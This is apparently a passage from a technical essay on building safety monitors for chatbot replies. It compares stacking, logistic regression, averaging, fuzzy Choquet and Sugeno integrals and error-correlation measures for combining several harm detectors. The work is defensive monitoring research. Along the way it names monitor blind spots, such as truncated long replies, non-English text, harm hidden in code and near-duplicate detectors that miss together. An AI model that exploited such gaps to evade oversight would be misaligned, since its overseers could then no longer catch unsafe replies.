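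A combination with unstable weights can still predict well. *Super Learner* (van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard, 2007) combined six regression methods on 200 simulated observations and got the weights −0.73, −0.92, 0.86, 0.61, 1.06 and 0.05. The combination nevertheless had about half the squared error of the best single method. When two inputs are nearly the same, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the weighted sum. The division of weight starts to matter when the inputs differ, for example because a vendor has updated one detector but not the other. This is a good reason to restrict or penalise a monitor's weights even if doing so doesn't improve its results on the current test set.

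### What the Super Learner guarantees

"Super Learner" is the name that van der Laan and colleagues gave to stacking with a proof attached. Call the excess error of a prediction rule its mean squared error minus that of the best possible rule. For any δ above zero, they show that

average excess error of the fitted combination ≤ (1 + δ) × average excess error of the best combination + C × V × log(n) / n,

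where V is the number of folds, n is the number of labelled items, and C is a constant that depends on δ. The "best combination" is the one that somebody who knew the true distribution would choose from the same family of combinations. The last term shrinks as n grows, so with enough data the fitted weights do almost as well as the ideal ones. A weighted sum can also put all its weight on one detector, so in the long run stacking does at least as well as the best detector.

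The theorem assumes that the labelled items are independent draws from one source, that all outcomes and predictions are bounded, and that the number of weightings considered doesn't grow too fast with n. Statisticians would consider these conditions mild, but the first fails as soon as attackers change their methods. The guarantee also concerns squared error averaged over all items, so if one reply in 10,000 is unsafe, a rule can have a tiny squared error and miss every unsafe reply. And since C may be large, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a set with 60 unsafe replies.

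Chen and colleagues prove that, for finite samples, a version of stacking has strictly lower expected error than the best single model chosen by a standard criterion, and that the gain is largest when the signal is weak relative to the noise. But the proof is for nested regression models with a known noise level, which are very different from a probe and a prompted judge.

The gains on real data vary. Van der Laan and colleagues predicted the drug resistance of 740 HIV samples with six methods, and the combination had 13% less error than the best of them. On records of 442 diabetes patients, the combination only matched the best method.

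The weights in the HIV example show how stacking handles near-copies. Ordinary linear regression was the best single method. A penalised form of linear regression had 3% more error, and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) had 2% more. Stacking gave the random forest a weight of 0.51 but the penalised regression only 0.08, presumably because the penalised regression mostly repeated what the ordinary one supplied.

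### Logistic regression or something more flexible

A flexible second classifier could learn rules that no weighted sum can express, such as "trust the judge's score unless the probe's score is very low". With few labels, though, it will mostly learn noise. Wolpert explained this with a single detector that is right 70% of the time, whichever answer it gives. Suppose the second classifier treats each possible answer separately and follows the majority of the labelled examples with that answer. With only one example per answer, it reverses the detector's answer 30% of the time, and on Wolpert's assumptions accuracy falls from 70% to 58%. With five examples per answer, accuracy is still only about 63%. Pooling evidence across many answers fixes this, so Wolpert recommended second classifiers that are "relatively global, nonvolatile and smooth".

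Ting and Witten's experiments support his view. A decision tree trained on the probabilities did worse than the best single classifier on seven of the ten datasets. With 200 training examples, its error was 41.7%, compared with 31.3% for the linear second classifier and 32.8% for the best single one. With 20,000 examples, the tree did better than the best single classifier, but its error was still higher than the linear one's, at 22.3% compared with 20.7%. They didn't test logistic regression, although they named a version of it as a candidate. They tried a neural network on one dataset, where it had the same error as the linear model but took 4,790 seconds to train instead of 2.9.

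A penalty on the size of the weights makes logistic regression even more stable, and cross-validation can set the penalty's strength. *concrete* (2023), a paper on survival analysis software, recommends using methods with such a penalty built in, and fewer candidate models, when there is little data. Anyone who suspects a more flexible second stage would help can add it as another candidate and compare held-out performance. The *Super Learner* tutorial applies the same test to stacking as a whole, and prefers the combination to the best single candidate only if the combination is meaningfully better.

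### Weights that depend on the item

Sometimes people know in advance where a detector is weak. For example, a text classifier trained mainly on English should get less weight on a reply in Thai. Adding "not in English" as another input to a logistic regression only raises or lowers the combined score for all non-English replies. It doesn't reduce the weight given to the classifier's score.

*Feature-Weighted Linear Stacking* (2009) makes each weight a linear function of the item's features. If f is 1 for non-English replies and 0 otherwise, the text classifier's weight becomes a + c × f, and its contribution to the total is

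(a + c × f) × s = a × s + c × (f × s).

The right-hand side is an ordinary weighted sum with one extra input, the product f × s, so the same regression software can fit it. If c is negative, the score counts for less outside English.

*The NN-Stacking* (2019) trains a neural network to set the weights for each item, so nobody has to choose the features by hand. In its worked example, two regression methods each fail in a different region of the data. Fixed weights can't correct this, because favouring either method gives poor predictions in the region where that method fails.

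Letting the weights depend on features adds coefficients. With seven detectors and four features, each weight has a fixed part and four feature coefficients, which makes 35 in total. That is a lot to estimate from 60 unsafe replies. For most monitors, it is more realistic to use one or two features with a known reason behind them, such as language or length.

### When a plain average does as well

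A common objection to stacking is that a plain average of the detectors' scores often does as well, without a second classifier to train. Economists have found the same with forecasts so often that they call it the forecast combination puzzle.

Ting and Witten compared stacking with a majority vote. They note that Breiman had found voting to have almost the same error as averaging the probabilities. Stacking had the lower error on eight of the ten datasets, but the gain depended mostly on how much the classifiers differed in accuracy. On a credit dataset where two of the three classifiers were about equally good, the vote was wrong 16.1% of the time and stacking 16.2%. On a vowel-recognition dataset, one classifier was wrong 2.6% of the time and another 51%. There the vote was wrong 13.0% of the time and stacking 2.5%.

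The explanation is that learned weights contain estimation error and equal weights don't. A calculation shows how large the effect is. Suppose that seven detectors err independently, that their scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that the system may flag 1% of safe replies. The ideal weight for each detector is then proportional to its separation, d′. Suppose also that safe replies are plentiful, so that only the detectors' average scores on unsafe replies are uncertain. With 20 labelled unsafe replies, each d′ has a standard error of 0.22, and a detector whose true d′ is 0.4 can easily come out at 0.2 or 0.6. The recall is approximately:

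| Rule | Seven equal detectors (d′ = 0.8) | One good detector (d′ = 1.8) and six weak ones (d′ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 6% | 30% |
| Plain average | 42% | 23% |
| Weights learned from 20 unsafe replies | 39% | 36% |
| Weights learned from 200 unsafe replies | 41% | 39% |
| Ideal weights | 42% | 39% |

When all the detectors are equally good, learned weights cannot beat a plain average, but they score only three points lower even with just 20 unsafe replies. With one good detector and six weak ones, the plain average is worse than the good detector alone, and learned weights are better than both.

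Learning is harder in real cases than in this calculation, because the scores are correlated, the curves aren't bell-shaped, and the labelled replies may differ from next month's traffic. A sensible compromise is to penalise the weights for their distance from the plain average instead of from zero. With few labels, the second classifier stays close to the average and moves away only as evidence accumulates.

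### Combining without labels

The weights can also be estimated without any labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often individual doctors make mistakes when nobody knows the right answers. Their method starts with a guess about each item, estimates every rater's error rates from the guesses, uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. It assumes that raters err independently given the true label, so any agreement beyond chance must come from that label. For two detectors with recalls r₁ and r₂ and false positive rates f₁ and f₂, the covariance between their verdicts is then π(1 − π)(r₁ − f₁)(r₂ − f₂), where π is the share of unsafe items, and three detectors give enough of these covariances to compare all three. But if two of the detectors are near-copies,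 their constant agreement makes both look excellent and the third look poor, even if the third is the best. When harm is rare, the detectors may also agree mostly on some harmless class of replies, such as chemistry homework, and the method will then label that class unsafe. Qu, Tan and Kutner (1996), in *Random Effects Models in Latent Class Analysis for Evaluating Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, allow for dependence by adding a hidden quantity for each item that moves all the tests' results together. However, Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models for Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, found that models with different kinds of dependence can fit the same verdicts almost equally well and still give different error rates, so choosing between them requires some labelled items.

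## Fuzzy aggregation: weights that depend on which detectors agree

Logistic regression gives each detector a fixed weight, regardless of the other detectors' scores. If two detectors are near-copies, it splits the weight between them. That works when both flag a reply, but when only one does, its share can be too small. Fuzzy aggregation can give a weight to every group of detectors, so what one detector adds depends on which others agree with it.

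### Degree of membership and probability

Fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, allows an item to belong to a set partly, with a degree of membership from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). "This reply is 0.7 harmful" can therefore state a probability or a degree of membership. As a probability, it means that 70% of replies with this score are harmful and the rest are harmless. As a degree of membership, it means that the reply is partly harmful, like diet advice that is mostly sound but recommends too long a fast, and that someone who knew everything about the reply would still call it 0.7 harmful.

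Suppose two detectors both give the diet advice 0.7, and the system blocks replies at 0.8. If the scores are calibrated probabilities on a test set that is half unsafe, and the detectors err independently, each score has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Multiplying the ratios gives odds of 5.4 to 1, or a probability of 84%, so the system blocks the reply. If the scores are degrees of membership in the set of harmful replies, the detectors' agreement doesn't make the advice more harmful, so the combined score is still 0.7 and the reply goes through. A human reviewer is also more useful under the first reading, because they can find out whether the reply is actually unsafe. Under the second, they would only confirm the 0.7, and it would be better to cut the sentence about fasting.

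In all the fuzzy rules below, as in the second reading, if every detector gives the same score, that is also the combined score. In general, the combined score lies between the lowest and highest detector scores. It isn't a probability, and its threshold has to be set using labelled data.

A judge's grade from 1 to 5 is closer to a degree of membership and a text classifier's output is closer to a probability, though neither fits exactly. Kuncheva, Bezdek and Duin (2001), in *Decision Templates for Multiple Classifier Fusion*, describe fuzzy methods as treating a score as "support" for a class. They note that the outputs of a badly trained neural network may make no sense as probabilities.

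### From minimum and maximum to ordered weights

In fuzzy logic, the minimum stands for "and" and the maximum for "or", so these are the both and either rules applied to scores. In 1988, Ronald Yager proposed a family of rules that lie between them, the ordered weighted averages (OWA). Sort the scores from highest to lowest, so that s₍₁₎ is the highest, and compute

OWA = w₁s₍₁₎ + w₂s₍₂₎ + … + wₙs₍ₙ₎,

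where the weights are zero or more and add up to 1. Each weight belongs to a position in the ranking, whichever detector happens to be there. With three detectors, the weights 1, 0, 0 give the maximum, 0, 0, 1 the minimum, 0, 1, 0 the median, and three equal weights the mean. A team that wants at least two detectors to object, and prefers all three, might use 0, 0.7 and 0.3. The chemistry reply, with scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.75, then gets 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.785.

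An ordered weighted average doesn't depend on which detector gave which score. Suppose detectors A and B are near-copies and C works differently. The average is the same whether A and B score a reply 0.8 and C scores it 0.2, or A and C score it 0.8 and B scores it 0.2, even though the two detectors that agree in the second case work differently from each other. A weighted mean gives each detector its own weight, but the weights don't depend on whether the detectors agree.

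### Capacities and the Choquet integral

A capacity, also known as a fuzzy measure, gives a weight μ to every group of detectors. The empty group has weight 0, the full group has weight 1, and adding a detector to a group can never lower its weight. Nothing else is required. In particular, the weight of a group need not be the sum of its members' weights. For A, B and C, a capacity might look like this:

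| Group | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |

A and B together weigh hardly more than A alone because B mostly repeats A. A and C together weigh 0.95, the sum of their separate weights.

The Choquet integral, named after the French mathematician Gustave Choquet, uses these weights to average the scores:

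Choquet = (s₍₁₎ − s₍₂₎) × μ(G₁) + (s₍₂₎ − s₍₃₎) × μ(G₂) + … + s₍ₙ₎ × μ(Gₙ),

where Gᵢ is the group of the i detectors with the highest scores. One way to follow the formula is to start at a score of 0 and move up. Each stretch of the scale counts in proportion to the weight of the detectors whose scores reach that high.

If A and B score 0.8 and C scores 0.2, all three detectors reach 0.2, and that stretch counts in full. Only A and B reach the stretch from 0.2 to 0.8, so it counts at 0.55:

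0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.53.

If A and C score 0.8 and B scores 0.2, the upper stretch counts at 0.95:

0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.77.

An equal-weight mean gives 0.6 both times. A fairer comparison is a weighted mean with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which also discounts the copies:

| Detectors scoring 0.8 (the rest score 0.2) | Equal-weight mean | Weighted mean | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|
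| A only | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| C only | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The weighted mean ranks agreement between A and C above agreement between A and B, but it does so by permanently halving A's weight, even when A detects something and B doesn't. The Choquet integral gives A its full weight of 0.5 in that case and reduces it only when B duplicates A's detection.

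Whether A deserves full weight when B is silent depends on the reason for B's silence. With these capacities, the integral simplifies to

0.5 × max(A, B) + 0.05 × min(A, B) + 0.45 × C,

so it relies almost entirely on the higher of the two copies. That is sensible if B cuts off long replies and never received the harmful part, because its low score is then no evidence of safety. If A and B process the same text and differ only by random error, their average is a better guide than the higher score, and the weighted mean is the better rule.

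Grabisch's *The application of fuzzy integrals in Multicriteria Decision Making* gives an example with the same structure. A school grades students from 0 to 20 in mathematics, physics and literature, with weights of 3, 3 and 2. A student with 18, 16 and 10 averages 15.25 and beats a student with 14, 15 and 15, who averages 14.62. The school would prefer the all-rounder and suspects it is rewarding the same talent twice, since students who are good at mathematics are usually good at physics. Grabisch gives mathematics and physics a weight of 0.45 each but only 0.5 together, and gives either of them 0.9 together with literature. The first student now gets 13.9 and the second 14.9. Here, as in the early applications Grabisch lists, such as rating wood quality and printed colours, someone chooses the weights to express a preference, whereas a monitor's weights can make it misjudge which replies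 are unsafe.

Rearranging the formula shows how the Choquet integral relates to the simpler rules:

Choquet = s₍₁₎ × [μ(G₁) − μ(G₀)] + s₍₂₎ × [μ(G₂) − μ(G₁)] + … + s₍ₙ₎ × [μ(Gₙ) − μ(Gₙ₋₁)],

where G₀ is the empty group. Each score is multiplied by whatever its detector adds to the weight of the detectors ranked above it. If the weight of every group is the sum of its members' weights, a detector always adds its own weight, and the result is a weighted mean. If a group's weight depends only on its size, the amount added depends only on the position in the ranking, and the result is an ordered weighted average. In every other case, the integral is still a weighted sum for any given ranking of the detectors, but the weights change when the ranking does. The title of *Fuzzy Integral = Contextual Linear Order Statistic* (2020) puts this in six words and an equals sign.

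### The Sugeno integral and the λ-measure

Michio Sugeno's integral, from the 1970s, replaces multiplication and addition with minimum and maximum:

Sugeno = the highest value, over all i, of min(s₍ᵢ₎, μ(Gᵢ)).

The Sugeno integral takes the smaller of each group's weight and its lowest score, then returns the largest of these values across all groups. When A and B both score 0.8, the result is 0.55, because that is the pair's weight. When A and C both score 0.8, the result is 0.8, because the pair's weight is at least that high.

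Grabisch suggests that the Sugeno integral suits scores whose order is meaningful but whose differences are not, such as "low", "medium" and "high". It requires the scores and weights to be on the same scale, because the formula compares them. It also discards information. If A and B both rise from 0.8 to 0.99 while C stays at 0.2, the Sugeno integral remains at 0.55, but the Choquet integral rises from 0.53 to 0.63. For a monitor that may flag only 1% of safe replies, the ranking of the highest scores matters, so such ties are a handicap.

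Specifying a weight for every group is a lot of work, and Sugeno also proposed a shortcut. The λ-measure needs only the weights of the single detectors and calculates the rest. For two groups G and H with no detector in common,

μ(G and H) = μ(G) + μ(H) + λ × μ(G) × μ(H).

The value of λ follows from the requirement that the full group has weight 1. If gᵢ is the weight of detector i alone, λ is the solution above −1, other than zero, of

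1 + λ = (1 + λg₁)(1 + λg₂) … (1 + λgₙ).

If the single weights add up to exactly 1, λ is zero and the weights simply add.

This shortcut loses the feature that made capacities useful for near-copies. In the example, the single weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45 give λ = −0.73. The near-copies, A and B, then have a joint weight of 0.82, more than the 0.79 for A and C, which supply separate evidence. This happens because the same λ applies to every pair, which implies either that all the detectors partly repeat one another (λ below zero) or that they all reinforce one another (λ above zero).

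The weights for single classifiers often come from their accuracies, which causes another problem. When these weights are large, the Sugeno integral is close to the maximum score. In an example from Kuncheva and colleagues, three classifiers have accuracies of 63%, 70% and 66%. Using these as weights gives λ = −0.95 and a combined weight of at least 0.90 for any two classifiers. The classifiers' support is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for one class, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 for another. The integral chooses the first class because of the single score of 0.7, although the second class has the higher mean.

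### Learning a capacity from labelled items

A capacity for n detectors has 2ⁿ − 2 unknown weights, since there are 2ⁿ groups of detectors and the weights of the empty and full groups are fixed. A person could choose the 6 weights for three detectors by hand, but seven detectors require 126.

Learning them is closer to ordinary regression than it may seem. If A scores 0.9, C scores 0.6 and B scores 0.1, the Choquet integral is

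0.3 × μ(A) + 0.5 × μ(A and C) + 0.1.

The unknown weights appear only in a sum, each multiplied by a known number. In *Comparison of Fuzzy Integral-Fuzzy Measure based Ensemble Algorithms*, Agrawal, Pinar and colleagues therefore choose the weights that minimise the squared difference between this sum and the true labels, with a penalty on large weights. The weights must also obey the rule that adding a detector never lowers a group's weight, which makes this a quadratic programme, a standard type of optimisation problem. For seven detectors, the rule gives 441 constraints.

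Each labelled reply helps to estimate the weights of only a few groups. The reply above helps with the weights of A alone and of A and C together, and with seven detectors a reply helps with only six of the 126 weights. Near-copies make this worse. A and B usually give similar scores, so A and C rarely score a reply high when B scores it low, and the weight of A and C together would have to be learned from such replies. The example capacity would therefore have the least data where it differs most from a weighted mean.

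Grabisch later proposed k-additive capacities to reduce the number of unknowns. The idea is easiest to express in another form of the Choquet integral, which Marichal, in *Behavioral Analysis of Aggregation in Multicriteria Decision Aid*, uses:

Choquet = the sum, over all groups T, of a(T) × the lowest score in T.

The coefficient a(T) measures what the group T contributes beyond all its smaller subgroups, and it may be negative. A capacity is k-additive if a(T) is zero for every group of more than k detectors. A 1-additive capacity gives a weighted mean, and a 2-additive one adds a correction for each pair. The capacity for A, B and C happens to be 2-additive:

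Choquet = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × B + 0.45 × C − 0.45 × min(A, B).

The last term subtracts what the near-copies have in common, and no other correction is needed. The number of free coefficients now grows much more slowly:

| Detectors | Weighted mean | 2-additive capacity | Full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 27 | 126 |
| 10 | 9 | 54 | 1,022 |

Even 27 coefficients are a lot for a set with 60 unsafe replies.

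The Sugeno integral needs other methods because its formula isn't a sum. *On learning capacities of Sugeno integrals with systems of fuzzy relational equations* (2024) turns the training examples into equations that use minimum and maximum, then solves them. It also simplifies the capacity, for example by giving each group of more than q detectors the highest weight among its subgroups of at most q. *Multiple Instance Choquet Integral Classifier Fusion and Regression for Remote Sensing Applications* (2018) handles imprecise labels by learning from labels that apply to groups of items. This could suit a monitoring team that knows a conversation was harmful but not which reply was.

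### Comparisons with ordinary combiners

Cho and Kim (1995), in *Combining multiple neural networks by fuzzy integral for robust classification*, reported that the fuzzy integral was better than voting at recognising handwriting. Cho (1995), in *Synergy of Modular Neural Networks by Fuzzy Logic*, gives detailed figures for the same kind of task. He trained three neural networks to recognise characters written on a tablet, each using a different number of points along the pen's path, and tested them on ten writers. These are the percentages of characters recognised:

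| Rule | Numerals | Uppercase | Lowercase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 82.6 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| Majority vote | 84.9 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| Mean | 86.9 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| Sugeno integral | 88.1 | 76.1 | 80.3 |

The advantage over the plain mean was significant at the 5% level for all three kinds of character, but the advantage over a weighted mean was significant only for numerals and lowercase letters.

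However, the gain can't have come from accounting for which networks repeat each other. Cho used a λ-measure and scaled the networks' weights to add up to about 1, so λ was between −0.015 and 0.0003. Each network weighed about a third and each pair about two thirds, so the measure was almost exactly additive. With such weights, the Sugeno integral is the median of five numbers: the three scores, 1/3 and 2/3. One network can't raise a class's score much above a third without support from another. The improvement probably came from the same protection against one absurd score that a median offers.

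The choice of weights also greatly affected recognition rates. When Cho gave the networks weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in each of the six possible orders, the rate for lowercase letters ranged from 64.8% to 70.4%, compared with the 80.3% in the table.

Kuncheva and colleagues ran a broader comparison, mainly to test their own method, decision templates. A decision template is the average set of scores that the classifiers give to training items of one class. The method assigns a new item to the class whose template is most similar to the item's scores. They tried eleven measures of similarity, most from fuzzy set theory. With ordinary squared distance and only two classes, the method amounts to a weighted sum in which each detector's weight is the difference between its mean scores on unsafe and safe items. These weights ignore correlation between detectors, so two nearly identical detectors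 count twice.

One dataset consisted of 6,435 satellite image pixels showing six types of land, and the other of 5,404 speech sounds, either nasal or oral. Every classifier used a different pair of the available measurements, which gave six classifiers for the pixels and ten for the sounds. Many of them therefore had a measurement in common. The table shows the percentage of test items classified correctly after training on 100 or 2,000 items:

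| Rule | Pixels, 100 | Pixels, 2,000 | Sounds, 100 | Sounds, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 77.5 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| Majority vote | 80.9 | 82.2 | 75.5 | 76.1 |
| Maximum | 81.4 | 82.8 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| Mean | 82.6 | 83.9 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Sugeno integral, λ-measure | 81.8 | 82.8 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| Decision templates, squared distance | 83.0 | 84.6 | 75.0 | 77.1 |
| Logistic regression | 57.2 | 55.1 | 75.0 | 78.0 |

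The fuzzy integral ranked in the middle overall, within half a percentage point of the maximum in every column and never ahead of the mean. Decision templates did well on both datasets. Logistic regression failed on the pixels because the classifiers separated some types of land almost perfectly, which makes the fitted weights grow without limit. A penalty on the weights normally prevents this. On the sounds, where the task is a yes-or-no decision like a monitor's, logistic regression was the best combiner at every training size from 200 up. Kuncheva and colleagues fitted the second stage on the same items as the classifiers, so the trained combiners might have done better with held-out items.

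A later study, Kuncheva's *"Fuzzy" versus "nonfuzzy" in combining classifiers designed by Boosting* (2003), was more favourable to fuzzy methods. In ensembles built by boosting on six datasets, the fuzzy integral and decision templates consistently beat the majority vote, minimum, maximum, mean, product and naive Bayes, and were slightly better than the weighted majority vote normally used with boosting. But the comparison didn't include logistic regression or any other trained second classifier that uses the scores themselves, so it doesn't show whether fuzzy methods beat stacking.

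None of these tests used a capacity that could single out one pair as near-copies. Agrawal and colleagues did learn a full capacity, for five support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin) on twenty datasets. It was the best method, or statistically tied with the best, on 16 of them, compared with 15 for a majority vote of the same five classifiers. On a sonar dataset, the capacity reached 84.6% accuracy and the majority vote 83.8%. The five classifiers differed only in one setting, the width of a kernel, so they were probably all near-copies, and none was distinct enough for the capacity to give it more weight.

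Fuzzy integrals seem to be little used for monitoring language models. Recent systems use simpler rules, even where it should matter which detectors agree. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) describes BSDetector, which estimates confidence in a model's answer. It averages two measures of how consistent the model's repeated answers are, then averages the result with the model's own judgement of its answer, so the final score is a weighted average of all three. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system that detects harmful German tweets by a majority vote of nine language models. The models form three branches of three, and those in the same branch differ only in which portions of the data they were trained on. Five votes win, whether they come from two branches or all three. A capacity could give more weight to agreement across branches, which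 would help if models in the same branch tend to make the same mistakes.

### Whether a probabilistic classifier can do the same

The main objection to fuzzy integrals is that a flexible probabilistic classifier can learn the same interactions. The 2-additive formula is a weighted sum of the scores and of the lower score in each pair, so a logistic regression can include min(A, B) as an extra input and learn how much to subtract. Its output is an estimated probability, which can fall outside the range of the detectors' scores. Two independent detectors at 0.7 can give 0.84 where the evidence justifies it.

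Correlation alone doesn't require interactions either. If the scores follow bell curves with the same spreads and correlations on safe and unsafe replies, the logarithm of the joint likelihood ratio is a weighted sum, even if two detectors are very similar. The correlations affect the weights, which stacking can learn. A capacity helps only when how much one detector's score should count depends on another's score, as when B sometimes receives only part of a reply. No combiner, including a capacity, can find harm that every detector misses.

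Defenders of fuzzy integrals reply that a capacity is easier to interpret, and Marichal describes indices that summarise it. A detector's importance is the average amount it adds to a group's weight, over every order in which the detectors could join. In the example, this is 0.275 for A and for B and 0.45 for C, close to the weights of the weighted mean. The interaction index for a pair runs from −1 to 1, and here it is −0.45 for A and B and zero for the other pairs. Another index measures how close the rule is to the maximum. It is 0 for the minimum, 0.5 for the mean and 1 for the maximum. The example capacity scores 0.65, so the rule leans towards raising an alarm when only some detectors give high scores. These summaries help someone who has to approve a monitor, though the coefficient on min(A, B) in a logistic regression also shows that A and B overlap.

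The other reply is that a capacity's constraints help when training data are scarce. Raising one detector's score can never reduce the combined score, which rules out many absurd fits, and a person can set some of the weights without any data. If two vendors license the same underlying model, a team can give the pair hardly more weight than either detector alone before labelling any examples. Kuncheva and colleagues' results give this argument limited support. With 100 training items, the fuzzy integral beat logistic regression on the speech sounds by 75.7% to 75.0%, but the plain mean, which needs no training, reached 75.8%. With 200 items, logistic regression was ahead by 77.1% to 75.6%.

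A team that already knows which detectors are near-copies can take the simpler approach of merging their scores into one before stacking. It can use the mean if the detectors differ only by random error, or the maximum if one of them sometimes fails to process the whole reply. For A, B and C, this leaves two inputs, so the team has to fit only two weights and a constant from its few labelled unsafe replies.

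## Correlated errors and how to measure them

To find out whether two detectors are near-copies, a team has to compare which labelled replies each of them gets wrong. Suppose detectors A and B give verdicts on the same 1,000 unsafe replies:

| | B catches it | B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches it | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| A misses it | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Detector A misses 20% of the 1,000 replies and detector B misses 10%. If their errors were independent, they would have 20 misses in common (2% of the replies), but they have 60.

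### Error correlation and the joint miss rate

The error correlation, φ, is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two columns of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever a detector is wrong. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and p₁₂ is the share of unsafe replies that both detectors miss, then

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For A and B, this is 0.04 / 0.12 = 0.33. Rearranging gives the joint miss rate:

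p₁₂ = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the joint miss rate if the errors are independent, and the second is the excess due to correlation. Two detectors that each miss 20% of unsafe replies will both miss 4% if φ is 0, 12% if it is 0.5, and 20% if it is 1. A small φ matters more when errors are rare. If each detector misses 1%, a φ of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate elevenfold, from 0.01% to 0.11%.

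φ should be calculated separately for misses (errors on unsafe replies) and false alarms (errors on safe replies). Suppose two detectors each miss 40% of unsafe replies and flag 1% of safe ones, and err independently within each class. On a test set that is half unsafe, φ for all replies together is 0.23 despite this independence, because both detectors make most of their errors on the unsafe half. On live traffic with one unsafe reply in 10,000, it is 0.002. If the detectors instead missed exactly the same unsafe replies, φ on live traffic would still be only 0.004, even though their misses would be perfectly correlated.

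The two correlations also affect the two rules differently. Suppose each detector flags 1% of safe replies. If φ on safe replies rises from 0 to 0.5, the both rule's false positive rate rises from 0.01% to 0.5%, while the either rule's falls from 2.0% to 1.5%. Correlated misses instead hurt the either rule and help the both rule.

### Why unequal miss rates cap φ

A and B can't both miss more replies than B misses alone, so their joint miss rate is at most 10% and φ is at most 0.08 / 0.12 = 0.67. In general, if p₁ is the larger miss rate, the cap is

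√(p₂(1 − p₁) / (p₁(1 − p₂))).

If one detector misses 50% of unsafe replies and the other misses 2%, φ can't exceed 0.14. At that maximum, the weaker detector misses every unsafe reply that the better one misses, so it adds no catches. Yet someone who saw only a φ of 0.14 would probably conclude that the two detectors were nearly independent. Reporting φ with its maximum, or with the raw counts, is therefore worthwhile whenever the detectors differ much in quality.

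### Other measures of shared error

Three other measures are common. The double-fault rate is the joint miss rate itself. Yule's Q-statistic multiplies the two counts where the detectors agree and the two where they disagree, then compares the products:

Q = (760 × 60 − 140 × 40) / (760 × 60 + 140 × 40) = 0.78.

The tetrachoric correlation treats each verdict as a hidden bell-curve score cut off at a threshold, and estimates the correlation between the two hidden scores. For A and B, the measures compare as follows:

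| Measure | If A and B erred independently | Actual value | If A missed everything B misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-fault rate | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| φ | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Q-statistic | 0 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Tetrachoric correlation | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |

The double-fault rate is the most directly useful measure, but it depends on both how often each detector misses and how similar their misses are. Two independent detectors that each miss 30% have a double-fault rate of 9%, while two identical ones that miss 5% have a rate of 5%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) corrects for the individual miss rates by dividing the double-fault rate by the rate expected if the detectors were independent. For A and B, that ratio is 3.

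The maximum of Q is always 1, but Q reaches it whenever one detector misses every example the other misses, even if it misses far more examples overall.

The tetrachoric correlation is useful because φ depends on the thresholds. Suppose two detectors' scores on unsafe replies follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. If the thresholds make each detector miss half the replies, φ is 0.33. If each misses 10%, φ is 0.25, and if each misses 1%, it is 0.12. A φ measured at lenient thresholds therefore can't predict joint misses at strict ones, but the tetrachoric correlation can if the bell curves are a fair description. A team that has the graded scores can correlate them directly instead of estimating hidden ones, again separately for unsafe and safe replies, and count the joint misses at the thresholds it intends to use.

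### Shared data and shared inputs

Shared training data is one cause of correlated errors. If the public datasets contain few harmful requests in Thai, three vendors' classifiers trained on them will probably all be weak in Thai. As Ghanem points out, choosing a different vendor doesn't guarantee different training data, and two vendors may license the same base model.

Detectors can also make correlated errors because they share an input. A text classifier and a prompted judge both use the text of a reply. If the system cuts off long replies before passing them on, neither detector receives harmful text that comes after the cut, even if the two work very differently. A probe on the chatbot's activations doesn't use the shortened text, so it may still detect the harmful part.

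In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared pairs of models from the same provider with pairs from different providers. On a mix of four fairly easy benchmarks, the average φ was 0.53 for same-provider pairs and 0.46 for the others. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Most of the correlation remained across providers, possibly because providers train on much the same data or because some questions are harder than others.

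### Items that are hard for everyone

If some inputs are harder than others, even independently built systems will have correlated failures. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority of their outputs. The proof also applies to detectors.

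Let θ(x) be the probability that a detector, picked at random from all those that separate teams might build, gets item x wrong. Two detectors picked independently both get that item wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all items, the joint error rate is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the joint error rate under independence, and the variance is the amount by which the actual joint error rate exceeds it. The variance is zero only if every item that can occur is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected under independence.

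Differences in difficulty between unsafe replies may be much larger. Suppose 80% of unsafe replies are plainly worded and each detector misses 5% of those, while the other 20% are in code and each detector misses 80% of them. Each detector then misses 20% overall. Two detectors both miss

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13%,

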